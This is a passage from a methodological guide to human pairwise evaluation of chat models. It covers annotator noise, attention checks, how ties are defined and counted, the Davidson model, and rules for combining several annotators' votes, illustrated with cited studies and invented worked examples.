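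Hosking and colleagues prompted models to sound either authoritative or unsure, then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. Overall ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded, but this could be because confidence raises ratings or because good answers sound confident. The study also used ratings of single answers instead of wins and losses.

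Asking about accuracy separately is not enough if annotators can't check the facts. When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to judge accuracy alone, short answers with several major errors got an Elo rating of 955, and short correct answers got 963. That gap gives the answers with errors an expected score of 49% against the correct ones, so the crowd workers hardly distinguished them.

Annotators also let their overall impression affect their answers to specific questions, which is known as the *halo effect*. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by including answers that a model had written for a different request. Crowd workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false. In a small study, the halo effect would appear as nearly identical results on every question.

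A sensible design decides the verdict with one overall question, chosen in advance. Someone else who can check correctness can judge it separately, so that neither judgement influences the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, also recommend asking for an overall preference directly, because separate qualities can't be combined into one in any simple way.

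More detailed guidelines can increase agreement between annotators without improving their judgements. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles classified television programmes by violence. Their precise rules produced high agreement among coders, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have agreed with.

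### Reducing noise but keeping real disagreement

Kraus and Kroll distinguish *noise*, meaning disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions, from *signal*, meaning disagreement caused by people's different experiences and values. How much of each to expect depends on the task. They describe three types, which apply to chat models roughly as follows:

| Type of judgement | Example for a chat model | What disagreement probably means |
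|---|---|---|
| Manifest: directly observable | Did the answer stay under 100 words? | Someone made a mistake |
| Latent pattern: definable, with unclear cases | Did it follow the instruction? | A mistake or a truly unclear case |
| Latent projective: depends on personal beliefs and experience | Is the condolence letter warm enough? | People differ |

Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot, after which the researcher considers whether clearer instructions would resolve each disagreement. The question needs rewriting if two annotators disagree because one thought that length should count, but not if they disagree about how warm a letter should be. They advise keeping this second kind of disagreement in the analysis. A majority vote hides it, so the researcher should at least publish the individual judgements.

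Training also reduces noise. Kraus and Kroll gave participants an example question and a practice question first, and they advise keeping tasks short to avoid errors from tiredness. The practice pairs should come from outside the study and include cases where the shorter or plainer answer is better, or the training may teach annotators the researcher's taste. If training was too short, an annotator's first ten or so judgements will differ from the later ones.

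### Screening and attention checks

Crowd platforms let researchers select workers by their record. Wu and Aji required 5,000 completed tasks and a 99% success rate, but their workers still missed major errors. A good record suggests that a worker is diligent, though not that they can check an answer about medicine.

Attention checks catch people who are not reading. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) collected judgements of posts about well-being, and each set of 30 posts included three items that told the participant which label to choose. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. Six of the 86 participants in Kraus and Kroll's study failed the attention check. In a comparison of chat models, a natural check is a pair in which one answer was written for a different instruction. Hosking and colleagues used such pairs, and annotators rated the misplaced answer lower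 over 97% of the time.

The same annotators still missed factual errors, so people can pass an attention check without checking facts. The check protects against random answers, which move the net win rate towards zero. If the true rate is +20 points and a fifth of judgements are random, the expected result is +16. The researcher should set the rule for excluding annotators before looking at the results, because knowing the results makes it tempting to exclude those who preferred the other model.

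A newer problem is that annotators may ask a chatbot to do the task, and the study would then report a model's judgements as human ones. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 participants in total and found that the share of responses written with a language model ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They tested measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste, which reduced the use of AI but did not necessarily improve the data. They recommend recording keystrokes.

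In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowd workers reported seeing some that a model had written. Writing style was the most common sign. A study that records only clicks has no writing to examine, so asking annotators for a short written reason can help reveal AI use.

### Recording time and reasons

Judgement times help identify annotators who did not read the answers. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read, so a series of 15-second judgements is suspicious. Wu and Aji made annotators wait 20 seconds before submitting, which prevents instant clicking but is hardly enough time to check a fact. Very long times usually mean someone took a break. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records of over 30 minutes from their time calculation.

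Written reasons also help explain why a model won or lost, which a count of wins does not show. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped their experts' reasons and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

However, the reasons people give are not a reliable record of why they made a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when their choice was swapped for the one they had rejected, an effect called *choice blindness*. If people can overlook a reversed preference, they can probably also give a plausible reason that had little to do with their decision.

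### Why compare answers instead of rating them

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested whether ratings from 1 to 5 reflect what people prefer. Ninety crowd workers rated stories written by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Based on earlier research, the authors expected people to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to those of the smallest model, and to have no preference between human stories and those of the largest model. The ratings matched only two of these five expectations, and workers rated the largest model's stories significantly higher than the human ones.

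Ratings can mislead even when all annotators use the same part of the scale. The step from 1 to 2 may feel larger than the step from 4 to 5, in which case the average means little. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that averaging can even reverse the true preference.

They report that their tests had nearly full power, so a small sample should not explain the failure. That claim is doubtful for the two comparisons between neighbouring model sizes where they found no significant difference. They calculated power from the differences they had observed, and when an observed difference is not significant, the test has less than about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

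The experiment also gives limited support for win, tie and loss judgements, because the method that recovered all five results didn't use them. Instead, each person read five stories from each writer and then gave the percentage chance that one was the better writer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also criticise comparisons of single answers, because a model can win most of them and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails badly.

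Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. The lawyers in their study compared some outputs in pairs and scored others against a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. The pairwise comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time. The median time was 1.9 minutes for pairwise comparison and 4.7 minutes for rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been faster and more accurate in pairwise comparison partly because they simply chose the longer document.

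A win over another model, as with the Tülu models, does not show that the answer is acceptable. A researcher can also ask annotators whether each answer is good enough to use. Alternatively, each model can be compared with a human answer of known quality, as *GDPval* does. The best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons, which is more informative than a win over another model.

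### When annotators cannot check the answers

As models take on longer and more specialised work, fewer people can judge it. The tasks in *GDPval* take a professional seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore used graders from the relevant occupation, who needed over an hour for each comparison. At that pace, a study in which three annotators each judge 108 pairs would take at least 324 hours. It would cost about $40,000 at $125 an hour, the rate Yang and colleagues used to value most of their lawyers' time.

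Even experts find such comparisons difficult. In *GDPval*, two experts agreed 71% of the time. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* picked the output intended to be better only two times in three, and comparing outputs instead of scoring them helped the most senior lawyers least. The outputs may have differed less than intended, since the researchers varied quality only through the prompt. When GPT-5.4 compared outputs one quality level apart, it chose the one intended to be better in 69 and 67 of 100 cases.

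Good rubrics for each task can help annotators judge correctly. In *RubricBench* (2026), two annotators judged 100 pairs using rubrics. They chose the correct answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by a model. So an expert can write the rubrics once for less specialised annotators to apply, but model-written rubrics may lead them to the wrong answer.

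A small study that can't afford experts can leave out instructions that its annotators can't check, as Geng and colleagues did when they removed coding from the Koala test set. Its conclusions then apply only to the kinds of instructions that remain. Crowd workers' preference for one model's medical answers is evidence of which answers people like, but very weak evidence of which are correct.

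## What a tie means and how to count it

An annotator who cannot check two medical answers may well call them a tie. So may an annotator who thinks both are excellent, or one who is tired and wants to finish. Most small studies have a single tie button for at least five different situations:

| What the annotator means | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | Two correct answers to an easy factual question | The instruction is too easy to separate the models |
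| Both bad | Two programs that do not run | Neither model can handle this instruction |
| Different but equally good | One travel plan is cheaper, the other more restful | The strengths balance out, though a particular user may still care |
| Cannot tell | A layperson reads two answers about drug doses | The instruction needs a different annotator |
| Not worth the effort | Two 900-word answers at the end of a long session | Nothing about the models |

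Written guidelines can rule out some of these. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which tests how well text-only models think up images, allows a tie only if both answers are similarly strong, similarly weak, or have advantages that cancel out. Annotators may not use a tie to express uncertainty when one answer has a clear advantage. They flag truncated answers and ambiguous tasks separately, but still choose a winner or a tie where they can.

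Guidelines can also give the tie button an unexpected meaning. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Annotators were told to choose "Both are equal" only if necessary, meaning that they could not analyse the answers or both were garbage. If both answers were good, they had to pick the better one. An annotator's tie should therefore mostly mean "both bad" or "cannot tell". In the main text, the option is described as "equally good/bad", so a reader who skips the appendix would misunderstand it. The study also counts split votes as ties.

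### How the question changes the tie rate

*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allowed a tie only when two answers were indistinguishable in quality. Sixteen screened annotators gave four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs and rarely chose a tie. This rule is probably only part of the reason. The pairs compared answers from 32 models of very different sizes with those of one large model, so many of the answers must have differed clearly.

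*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) provides cleaner evidence, because the same people answered several questions about the same conversations. Participants in the project, called HUMAINE, judged which model won overall and which was better on particular qualities, including trust, ethics and safety. The annotators of *PRIMEAPE* likewise judged each pair on five separate criteria.

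| Source | What people judged | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Better answer | 4.9% |
| Petrova and colleagues | Overall winner | 10% |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Overall quality | 13.8% |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Relevance | 42.7% |
| Petrova and colleagues | Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Truthfulness | 72.4% |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Safety | 94.6% |

Petrova and colleagues suggest that models may have become similarly safe, or that people find safety hard to assess in conversations where it seldom comes up. In a study of 108 instructions, a tie rate of 65% would leave only about 38 decisive verdicts, while a rate of 4.9% would leave about 103.

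Annotators' habits also affect how many ties a study records. In *PRIMEAPE*, ties on overall quality ranged from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu, although both languages used translations of the same 20 instructions. Ties on naturalness ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French. The models' answers differed between languages, but with 15 annotators for seven languages, differences in what a few people counted as a tie could explain much of the variation.

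Published tie rates also depend on which buttons researchers count. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports 20.4% ties in 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons, while other analyses of Arena data report 30% to 40%. The difference probably comes from the site's fourth button, "both are bad", which received about 17% of the votes in one large sample. If 20.4% of the remaining votes were ties, about 34% of all votes would have no winner.

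### How many options to offer

| Scale | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two answers | Every judgement has a direction | Annotators must guess when they see no difference |
| Win, tie, loss | The share of pairs with no visible difference | The reason for a tie |
| Win, tie, loss, both bad | The share of pairs on which both models fail | The direction, when one bad answer is still the better one |
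| Five or more degrees, such as "slightly better" | The strength of each preference | A common meaning, since people use the degrees differently |

Forcing annotators to pick a winner adds noise. Suppose they would give 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses on 100 instructions. If they instead tossed a coin for each tie, they would give 55 wins on average, which matches the half-tie win rate. But the standard error would rise from 3.5 to 5.0 points, so the researcher would need about twice as many instructions to get the same precision. Real annotators may also favour the longer answer or the one on the left when they have no other reason to choose. Forced choice is still useful if annotators have faint preferences that they would otherwise record as ties.

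Researchers often merge "both bad" votes with ties, which hides how often both systems failed. *Personalized Soups* (2023) offered both options but counted either one as a tie. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI agents, keeps "both unacceptable" as a separate label and counts it as a tie only when calculating ratings, because it expresses no preference. Keeping the label separate is better and takes no extra work. Small studies can do this too. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) offered "Tie" and "Both Fail" in a study with 150 assessments for each pair of models.

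Unlike the other options, "both bad" depends on the annotator's standard for an acceptable answer, and standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million blind Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The extra votes came out of wins and losses, while the share of ties did not change. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change either. This shift matters little within a study that collects its judgements in a week, but that study's "both bad" rate is not comparable with one from a year earlier.

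If judges can say that a response is slightly or clearly better, the researcher has to decide whether slight preferences count as ties. In an invented example, 100 verdicts are split into 8 clear wins, 30 slight wins, 30 ties, 14 slight losses and 18 clear losses. The new model leads 38 to 32 if slight preferences count as wins and losses, but trails 8 to 18 if they count as ties. The researcher should choose the rule before seeing the verdicts and publish all five counts.

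For most small studies, three options (win, tie and loss) and a short follow-up question are probably enough. Annotators who choose a tie then say whether both answers were good, both were bad, their strengths balanced out, or they could not tell. With 324 judgements and a tie rate of 20%, this adds about 65 clicks. The follow-up question won't identify annotators who choose ties to save effort, but their judgement times might.

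### Whether a tie means that the models are equal

Chess ratings treat a draw as evidence that two players are equally strong, so the higher rating falls and the lower one rises. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes sense for chat models. It used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

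Tang and colleagues went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the two models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. They predicted a draw if the models' expected chances of winning were close enough. They did this with four rating systems, then repeated it without updating the ratings after draws, although they still had to predict the draws.

Ignoring the draws made every rating system's predictions more accurate on average. The relative gains were small, at 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. With Bradley–Terry on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

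To see when draws occur, Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, where both models may well give the same correct answer. A ratio of 1.37 would raise a draw rate of 35% to 48%. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. Draws were slightly rarer only among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, with ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

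Lee found a much stronger link with closeness. Across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive Arena votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% for pairs with a preference margin of 10 points or less. Lee measured closeness from the votes between the two models themselves, which is closer to what a study of two models observes, while Tang and colleagues used ratings that also reflect votes against other opponents. If the draws in Tang and colleagues' data include "both are bad" votes, as their high rate suggests, these could also weaken the link, because two unequal models can both fail.

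The work of Tang and colleagues is a good reason not to treat ties in such a study as proof of equal ability. A tie rate of 80% may only mean that most of the instructions were easy, and harder ones might reveal a difference between the same two models.

Ties are still worth keeping in a study that compares two models on fixed instructions. Tang and colleagues wanted to predict votes between changing pairs of models on changing queries, where a draw on an easy query pulls the ratings of two unequal models together. A study of only two models on fixed instructions has no ratings to distort. If people see no difference on half of the instructions, that is a result that someone deciding whether to switch models would want to know.

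### Dropping, splitting or keeping ties

Besides dropping ties or splitting them into half wins, a researcher can keep them as a third category. These invented studies of 100 instructions each show how the choice matters:

| Study | Wins | Ties | Losses | Share of decisive verdicts won | Half-tie win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60% | 55% |
| B | 12 | 80 | 8 | 60% | 52% |
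| C | 35 | 36 | 29 | 54.7% | 53% |

Dropping ties makes A and B look the same, although people saw a difference on half of the instructions in A and only a fifth in B. It also puts B ahead of C, while the half-tie win rate puts C ahead of B. Both orders are valid, because B's new model wins more often than C's when people have a preference, but people seldom have one in B.

The two rates are linked by a simple formula:

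half-tie win rate − 50% = (share of decisive verdicts won − 50%) × share of verdicts that are decisive

In study A, this gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 points, and in study B, 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. The pattern is much the same in real data. Lee calculated the preference margins of Arena pairs with different treatments of ties. At the 10th percentile, where the models are closely matched, the margin was 13.3 points without ties, 10.5 points with ties counted as half votes, and 9.3 points with every tie counted against the same model in each pair.

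Dropping ties suits a claim about which answer people prefer when they have a preference. Counting each tie as half a win suits a claim about how much a typical user would gain by switching models, provided a tie means that the user would be equally happy with either answer. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately keeps all the information but doesn't give a single number for ranking several models. A small study should publish all three counts and use the half-tie or net win rate as its main figure.

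None of these methods separates "both good" from "both bad". If both answers were good in all 50 of study A's ties, either model would satisfy users on those instructions. If both were bad, neither model would be much use for half of the requests. The half-tie win rate would be 55% in either case.

### The Davidson model

A study that compares three or more models needs a way to combine the results from different pairs. The Bradley–Terry model gives each chat model a positive strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, A beats B with probability a ÷ (a + b). This formula doesn't allow for ties, so researchers usually drop them or count each one as half a win for each model.

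Davidson's extension, published in 1970, adds a parameter ν (the Greek letter nu) for how readily people declare a tie:

P(A wins) = a ÷ (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) ÷ (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B wins) = b ÷ (a + b + ν√(ab))

If ν is 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For any ν, the ratio of wins to losses is a to b, so the strengths mean the same thing however many ties there are. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the older Rao–Kupper model, which also allows ties, lacks this property.

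With only two models, fitting Davidson's formula adds no information beyond the decisive share and the tie rate, and its results are harder to read. The best estimate of the strength ratio a/b is wins ÷ losses, and the best estimate of ν is ties ÷ √(wins × losses). The ratio is 1.5 in both Study A and Study B, while ν is 2.04 in A and 8.16 in B.

The formula can predict how two models would compare if each has been compared with a third. Suppose model X beats Y and Y beats Z, each by 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses. X is then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as Z. With ν = 2.04, the formula predicts that X would win 35.6% of comparisons with Z, tie 48.5% and lose 15.8%.

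The formula assumes that ties are most common between equally strong models. This need not contradict Tang and colleagues, because the predicted tie rate falls slowly as the gap in strength grows. With the same ν, it is 50.5% for equal models and still 38% when one is nine times as strong as the other. The assumption that a single ν fits every pair is more doubtful, since two versions of one model may tie more often than two unrelated models of the same strength.

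The extra parameter often changes little. *Polyrating* (2024) compared several formulas on Chatbot Arena data and found that Davidson's model and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicted results almost equally well, so it uses the simpler Bradley–Terry model by default. Davidson's model is worth using when a study compares three or more models, there are enough ties to estimate ν, and the tie rate itself is of interest. Petrova and colleagues, for example, gave each question its own ν, which measures how hard people found it to choose a winner.

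## Combining several judgements into one verdict

When three annotators judge the same pair of answers, most small studies combine their judgements by voting. Under *majority* voting, an option (win, tie or loss) becomes the verdict if more than half of the annotators choose it. Under *plurality* voting, it needs only more votes than any other option. With three annotators, the two rules always give the same result, because an option with at least two votes has both a majority and a plurality, and if all three disagree, no option has either. The rules can differ with larger panels. For example, if four annotators give two wins, one tie and one loss, a win has a plurality but not a majority.

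### How often votes split

Suppose each annotator independently chooses a win with probability w, a tie with probability t and a loss with probability l. The chance that the first chooses a win, the second a tie and the third a loss is w × t × l. Three annotators can give three different judgements in six orders, so:

chance of a split vote = 6 × w × t × l

If three judges vote independently with the same probabilities, the chance that one chooses win, one tie and one loss, leaving no majority, is highest when all three options are equally likely, at 6 × (1/3)³ = 22%. If the probabilities were instead 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 on every instruction, the chance would be 18%.

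Real panels may split less often than the invented one. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024), three people rated the correctness of single answers from 1 to 3, and at least two gave the same rating in 93.5% of cases. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs using four labels, two of them for ties. They all agreed on 70 pairs and gave three different labels on five. The invented case has more splits because people in it disagree equally on every instruction, while a real set usually includes some instructions on which nearly everyone agrees.

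Even a few split votes can make up a large share of the ties in a small study. At a rate of 6.5%, about seven of Li and colleagues' 108 pairs would be split votes. If Li and colleagues recorded these as ties, those seven would account for nearly a third of the 23 ties.

Researchers have four main ways to deal with a split vote. In the invented case, they lead to these results:

| Remedy | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net win rate |
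|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call it a tie | 50.0% | 28.4% | 21.6% | +28.4 points |
| Add a fourth annotator | 59.0% | 14.0% | 27.0% | +32.0 points |
| Drop the instruction | 61.0% | 12.7% | 26.3% | +34.6 points |
| Let the annotators discuss it | depends on who persuades whom | | | |

Recording a tie when no verdict has a majority makes some sense, because a tie lies between a win and a loss. Doostmohammadi and colleagues similarly used the middle rating when all three raters differed. The researcher should still report how many of the ties came from votes without a majority.

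When three annotators split between win, tie and loss, a fourth always settles the verdict, because whichever option they choose then has two votes. However, this lets one person decide the verdict. Dropping split instructions gives the largest lead because it removes pairs on which the panel had no overall preference, but the remaining instructions no longer represent the original sample. Discussion can bring out a factual error that two people missed, though the most confident or senior person may get their way. The researcher should keep the original judgements whatever the outcome.

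Some studies call in a third annotator only when the first two disagree. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), two graduate students judged each item, and a third annotator decided the only item on which they disagreed. This takes fewer judgements than having three annotators judge every item, and it gives the same verdicts because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. In the invented case, the first two annotators agree 38% of the time, so the researcher needs about 13% fewer judgements. When the first two disagree, the third can still choose the remaining option, which leaves a three-way split.

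### Why voting changes the result

In the invented case, 50% of judgements are wins and 30% are losses, a net win rate of +20 points. Voting with three annotators raises it to +28.4, although nobody's preferences have changed. A larger panel raises it further:

| Annotators per instruction | Win | Tie | Loss | No majority | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0% | +20 points |
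| 3 | 50% | 10.4% | 21.6% | 18% | +28.4 points |
| 5 | 50% | 5.8% | 16.3% | 27.9% | +33.7 points |

Each figure for three annotators is the chance of exactly two matching votes plus the chance of three. For a loss, this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. An option that fewer than half of people choose rarely gets two votes out of three, and even less often three out of five. With five annotators, more than a quarter of instructions have no majority because the votes split 2:2:1, which *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* counts as a tie.

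The two net win rates answer different questions. The share of judgements estimates how often a person prefers the new model's answer. The share of verdicts estimates on how many instructions a panel of a given size prefers it. These can even point in opposite directions, as in this invented study of 100 instructions:

| Instructions | Votes on each | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 wins | Win |
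| 60 | 1 win, 2 losses | Loss |

The new model wins 180 of the 300 judgements, a net win rate of +20 points. But it wins only 40 of the 100 verdicts, a net win rate of −20 points, because people agree that it is better on some instructions but narrowly prefer the other model on the rest.

The verdicts alone therefore give little information about the individual judgements. If all three participants in Li and colleagues' study judged every pair, the 57 wins, 23 ties and 28 losses are compatible with a net win rate among individual judgements from −15 to +51 points. The lowest figure requires every win to have two votes for a win and one for a loss, and every loss to be unanimous. That is very unlikely, but the published counts don't rule it out.

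### Other rules in use

In *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2023) compared 16 open chat models on 50 questions. This gave 6,000 pairs of answers, of which two people judged 2,400 and one person judged the rest. If the two people agreed, their judgement became the verdict. If one chose a tie and the other had a preference, the preference became the verdict. If they preferred different answers, the verdict was a tie.

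This rule also widens a lead. With the invented probabilities, two annotators would give 45% wins, 34% ties and 21% losses, a net win rate of +24 points. Pairs with a single judgement would still have 20% ties and a net win rate of +20 points. The two parts of the dataset would therefore give different results even if people had the same preferences in both.

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, used a similar rule. Language models simulated the questions that US Supreme Court justices ask lawyers, and students chose the more realistic of two questions. They could also call the pair a tie or mark both questions as bad. When several students judged a pair, the researchers applied these steps in order:

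1. If everyone agreed, their choice became the verdict.
2. If anyone marked both questions as bad, the verdict was "bad".
3. If some chose a tie and the others all preferred the same question, that question won.
4. If students preferred different questions, the verdict was "disagree".

Zhang and colleagues calculated two win rates. The strict rate is wins divided by all verdicts. The weighted rate adds half of the ties to the wins before dividing, and counts "disagree" as a tie. "Bad" verdicts count in the total but credit neither model, so two evenly matched models both score below 50% when there are any "bad" verdicts.

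One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro won 62 comparisons and lost 41, with 26 ties and 23 "bad" verdicts. Its strict rate was 40.8% and its weighted rate 49.3%. The weighted rate is below 50% because of the "bad" verdicts, even though the model won more often than it lost. With that many "bad" verdicts, a model with equal wins and losses would score 42.4%.

The study also reports how many ties were disagreements between students. For the questions that real justices had asked, students preferred different questions in 22 of the 33 verdicts counted as ties.

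The choice of rule can reverse a result. The next table applies two rules to the same invented votes on 20 instructions. The majority rule records a tie when no judgement has a majority. The preference-over-tie rule discards tie votes if anyone prefers one answer, and records a tie if people prefer different answers.

| Votes | Instructions | Majority rule | Preference-over-tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|
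| 3 wins | 4 | Win | Win |
| 2 wins, 1 loss | 5 | Win | Tie |
| 1 win, 2 ties | 1 | Tie | Win |
| 1 win, 1 tie, 1 loss | 1 | Tie | Tie |
| 2 ties, 1 loss | 5 | Tie | Loss |
| 1 win, 2 losses | 1 | Loss | Tie |
| 3 losses | 3 | Loss | Loss |
| **Net win rate** | **20** | **+25 points** | **−15 points** |

These votes are an extreme case, chosen to make the difference between the rules large. The majority rule gives 9 wins, 7 ties and 4 losses, and the preference-over-tie rule gives 5 wins, 7 ties and 8 losses.

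The preference-over-tie rule makes sense if a tie vote means "I can't tell", because the annotator who can tell should decide. It makes less sense if a tie means "these are equally good", which is an opinion like any other. The rule also works badly with larger panels, where one opposing vote is enough to turn a win into a tie. With the invented probabilities, it produces ties 34% of the time with two annotators, 55% with three and 80% with five.

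Voting in two stages can also produce a winner when the annotators are evenly divided. In *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, 12 annotators worked in three groups of four. Each group voted, and then the three group results went to another vote. If two groups favoured the new model by three to one and the third opposed it by four to none, the new model would win with six of the 12 individual votes.

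Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used real votes from the public dataset MultiPref to measure the effect of rules for resolving disagreements. Two crowd workers and two experts had judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so the rule decided about half of their combined verdicts.

Jha then counted how often the crowd workers and the experts picked opposite winners. The rate was 2.5% when every disagreement within a group became a tie, and 29.8% when answer A won if either person in the group had voted for it. The second rule is flawed because it favours an answer for its label. On the pairs where both groups agreed internally, so no rule was needed, the rate was 9.2%.

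### Averaging the judgements or publishing them all

A researcher can avoid voting by scoring each win, tie or loss as +1, 0 or −1 and taking the average. In the invented case, this gives +20 points on average with any number of annotators. It also distinguishes a unanimous win (+1) from two wins and a loss (+1/3). For the 20 instructions in the table above, the average is +5 points, between the results of the two rules. *Command A* (2025), the report on a Cohere model, calculates a half-tie win rate without describing any vote on individual prompts.

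Doostmohammadi and colleagues preferred voting because it reduces the effect of outlier ratings. If one of three annotators mistakenly marks a clear win as a loss, the average for that instruction falls from +1 to +1/3, but the majority verdict is still a win. An average also hides some disagreement, since three ties score 0 and so do one win, one tie and one loss.

Publishing the full distribution solves most of these problems. Three annotators choosing among three options can produce only ten combinations of votes, from three wins to three losses. A paper can print the ten counts in a small table so that readers can apply whatever rule they prefer. This requires no extra judgements. The paper still needs a main number, and the researcher should choose how to calculate it before seeing the votes. The average is suitable for a claim about how often people prefer the new model, and the majority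 vote for a claim about what a panel would choose.

### Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy

Voting gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same influence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed it for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. Applied to preference judgements, it works as follows:

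1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the verdict on each instruction.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how common each verdict is. For each annotator, also estimate how often they choose a win, tie or loss when the verdict is a win, and do the same for ties and losses.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each verdict on each instruction. For a win, multiply the share of wins by the probability that each annotator would vote as they did if the verdict were a win. Do the same for a tie and a loss, then scale the three results so that they add up to 1.
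4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

The result can contradict the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two labels, of which label 1 applies to 20% of items and label 2 to 80%. Two annotators choose label 1 and the third chooses label 2:

| | If label 1 is correct | If label 2 is correct |
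|---|---|---|
| How common the label is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that annotator 1 chooses label 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that annotator 2 chooses label 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that annotator 3 chooses label 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability of label 1 is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768) = 11%, although it has two of the three votes. This is partly because label 1 is rare. But even if both labels were equally common, its probability would be only 34%, because the third annotator is more accurate than the other two. An annotator whose votes are unrelated to the right answer has no effect on the result, because their probabilities are the same in both columns and cancel out.

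A small study has little data for estimating how each annotator votes on true wins, ties and losses. Each annotator requires six probabilities, so a study with three annotators must estimate 20 values, including the overall shares of wins and ties. In a study like Li and colleagues', the estimates for true ties would depend on about 23 instructions.

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method and their own variant of it, which gives partial credit for uncertain verdicts. They used human judgements from MT-Bench, about seven per answer, and repeatedly left out some annotators. The six models' ranks varied by 0.26 places with majority voting, 0.22 with Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 with the variant. With only two annotators and 39 medical summaries, Dawid and Skene's method was no more stable than voting, and the variant was slightly less stable.

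The simulations with three labels per item are closest to a typical small study. In these, Dawid and Skene's method reduced the squared error of the models' scores by a quarter, but the new variant increased it by about a fifth. The paper nevertheless describes the variant as consistently better than majority voting. The simulations also assume that every item has a correct label, which is doubtful when people compare two condolence letters.

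### The dispute over majority labels

Majority voting reduces the effect of careless errors. If each of three annotators independently makes a mistake on 10% of clear wins and losses, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. At an individual error rate of 20%, it is wrong on 10.4%. Voting doesn't correct errors that the annotators share, such as when all three miss the same false claim.

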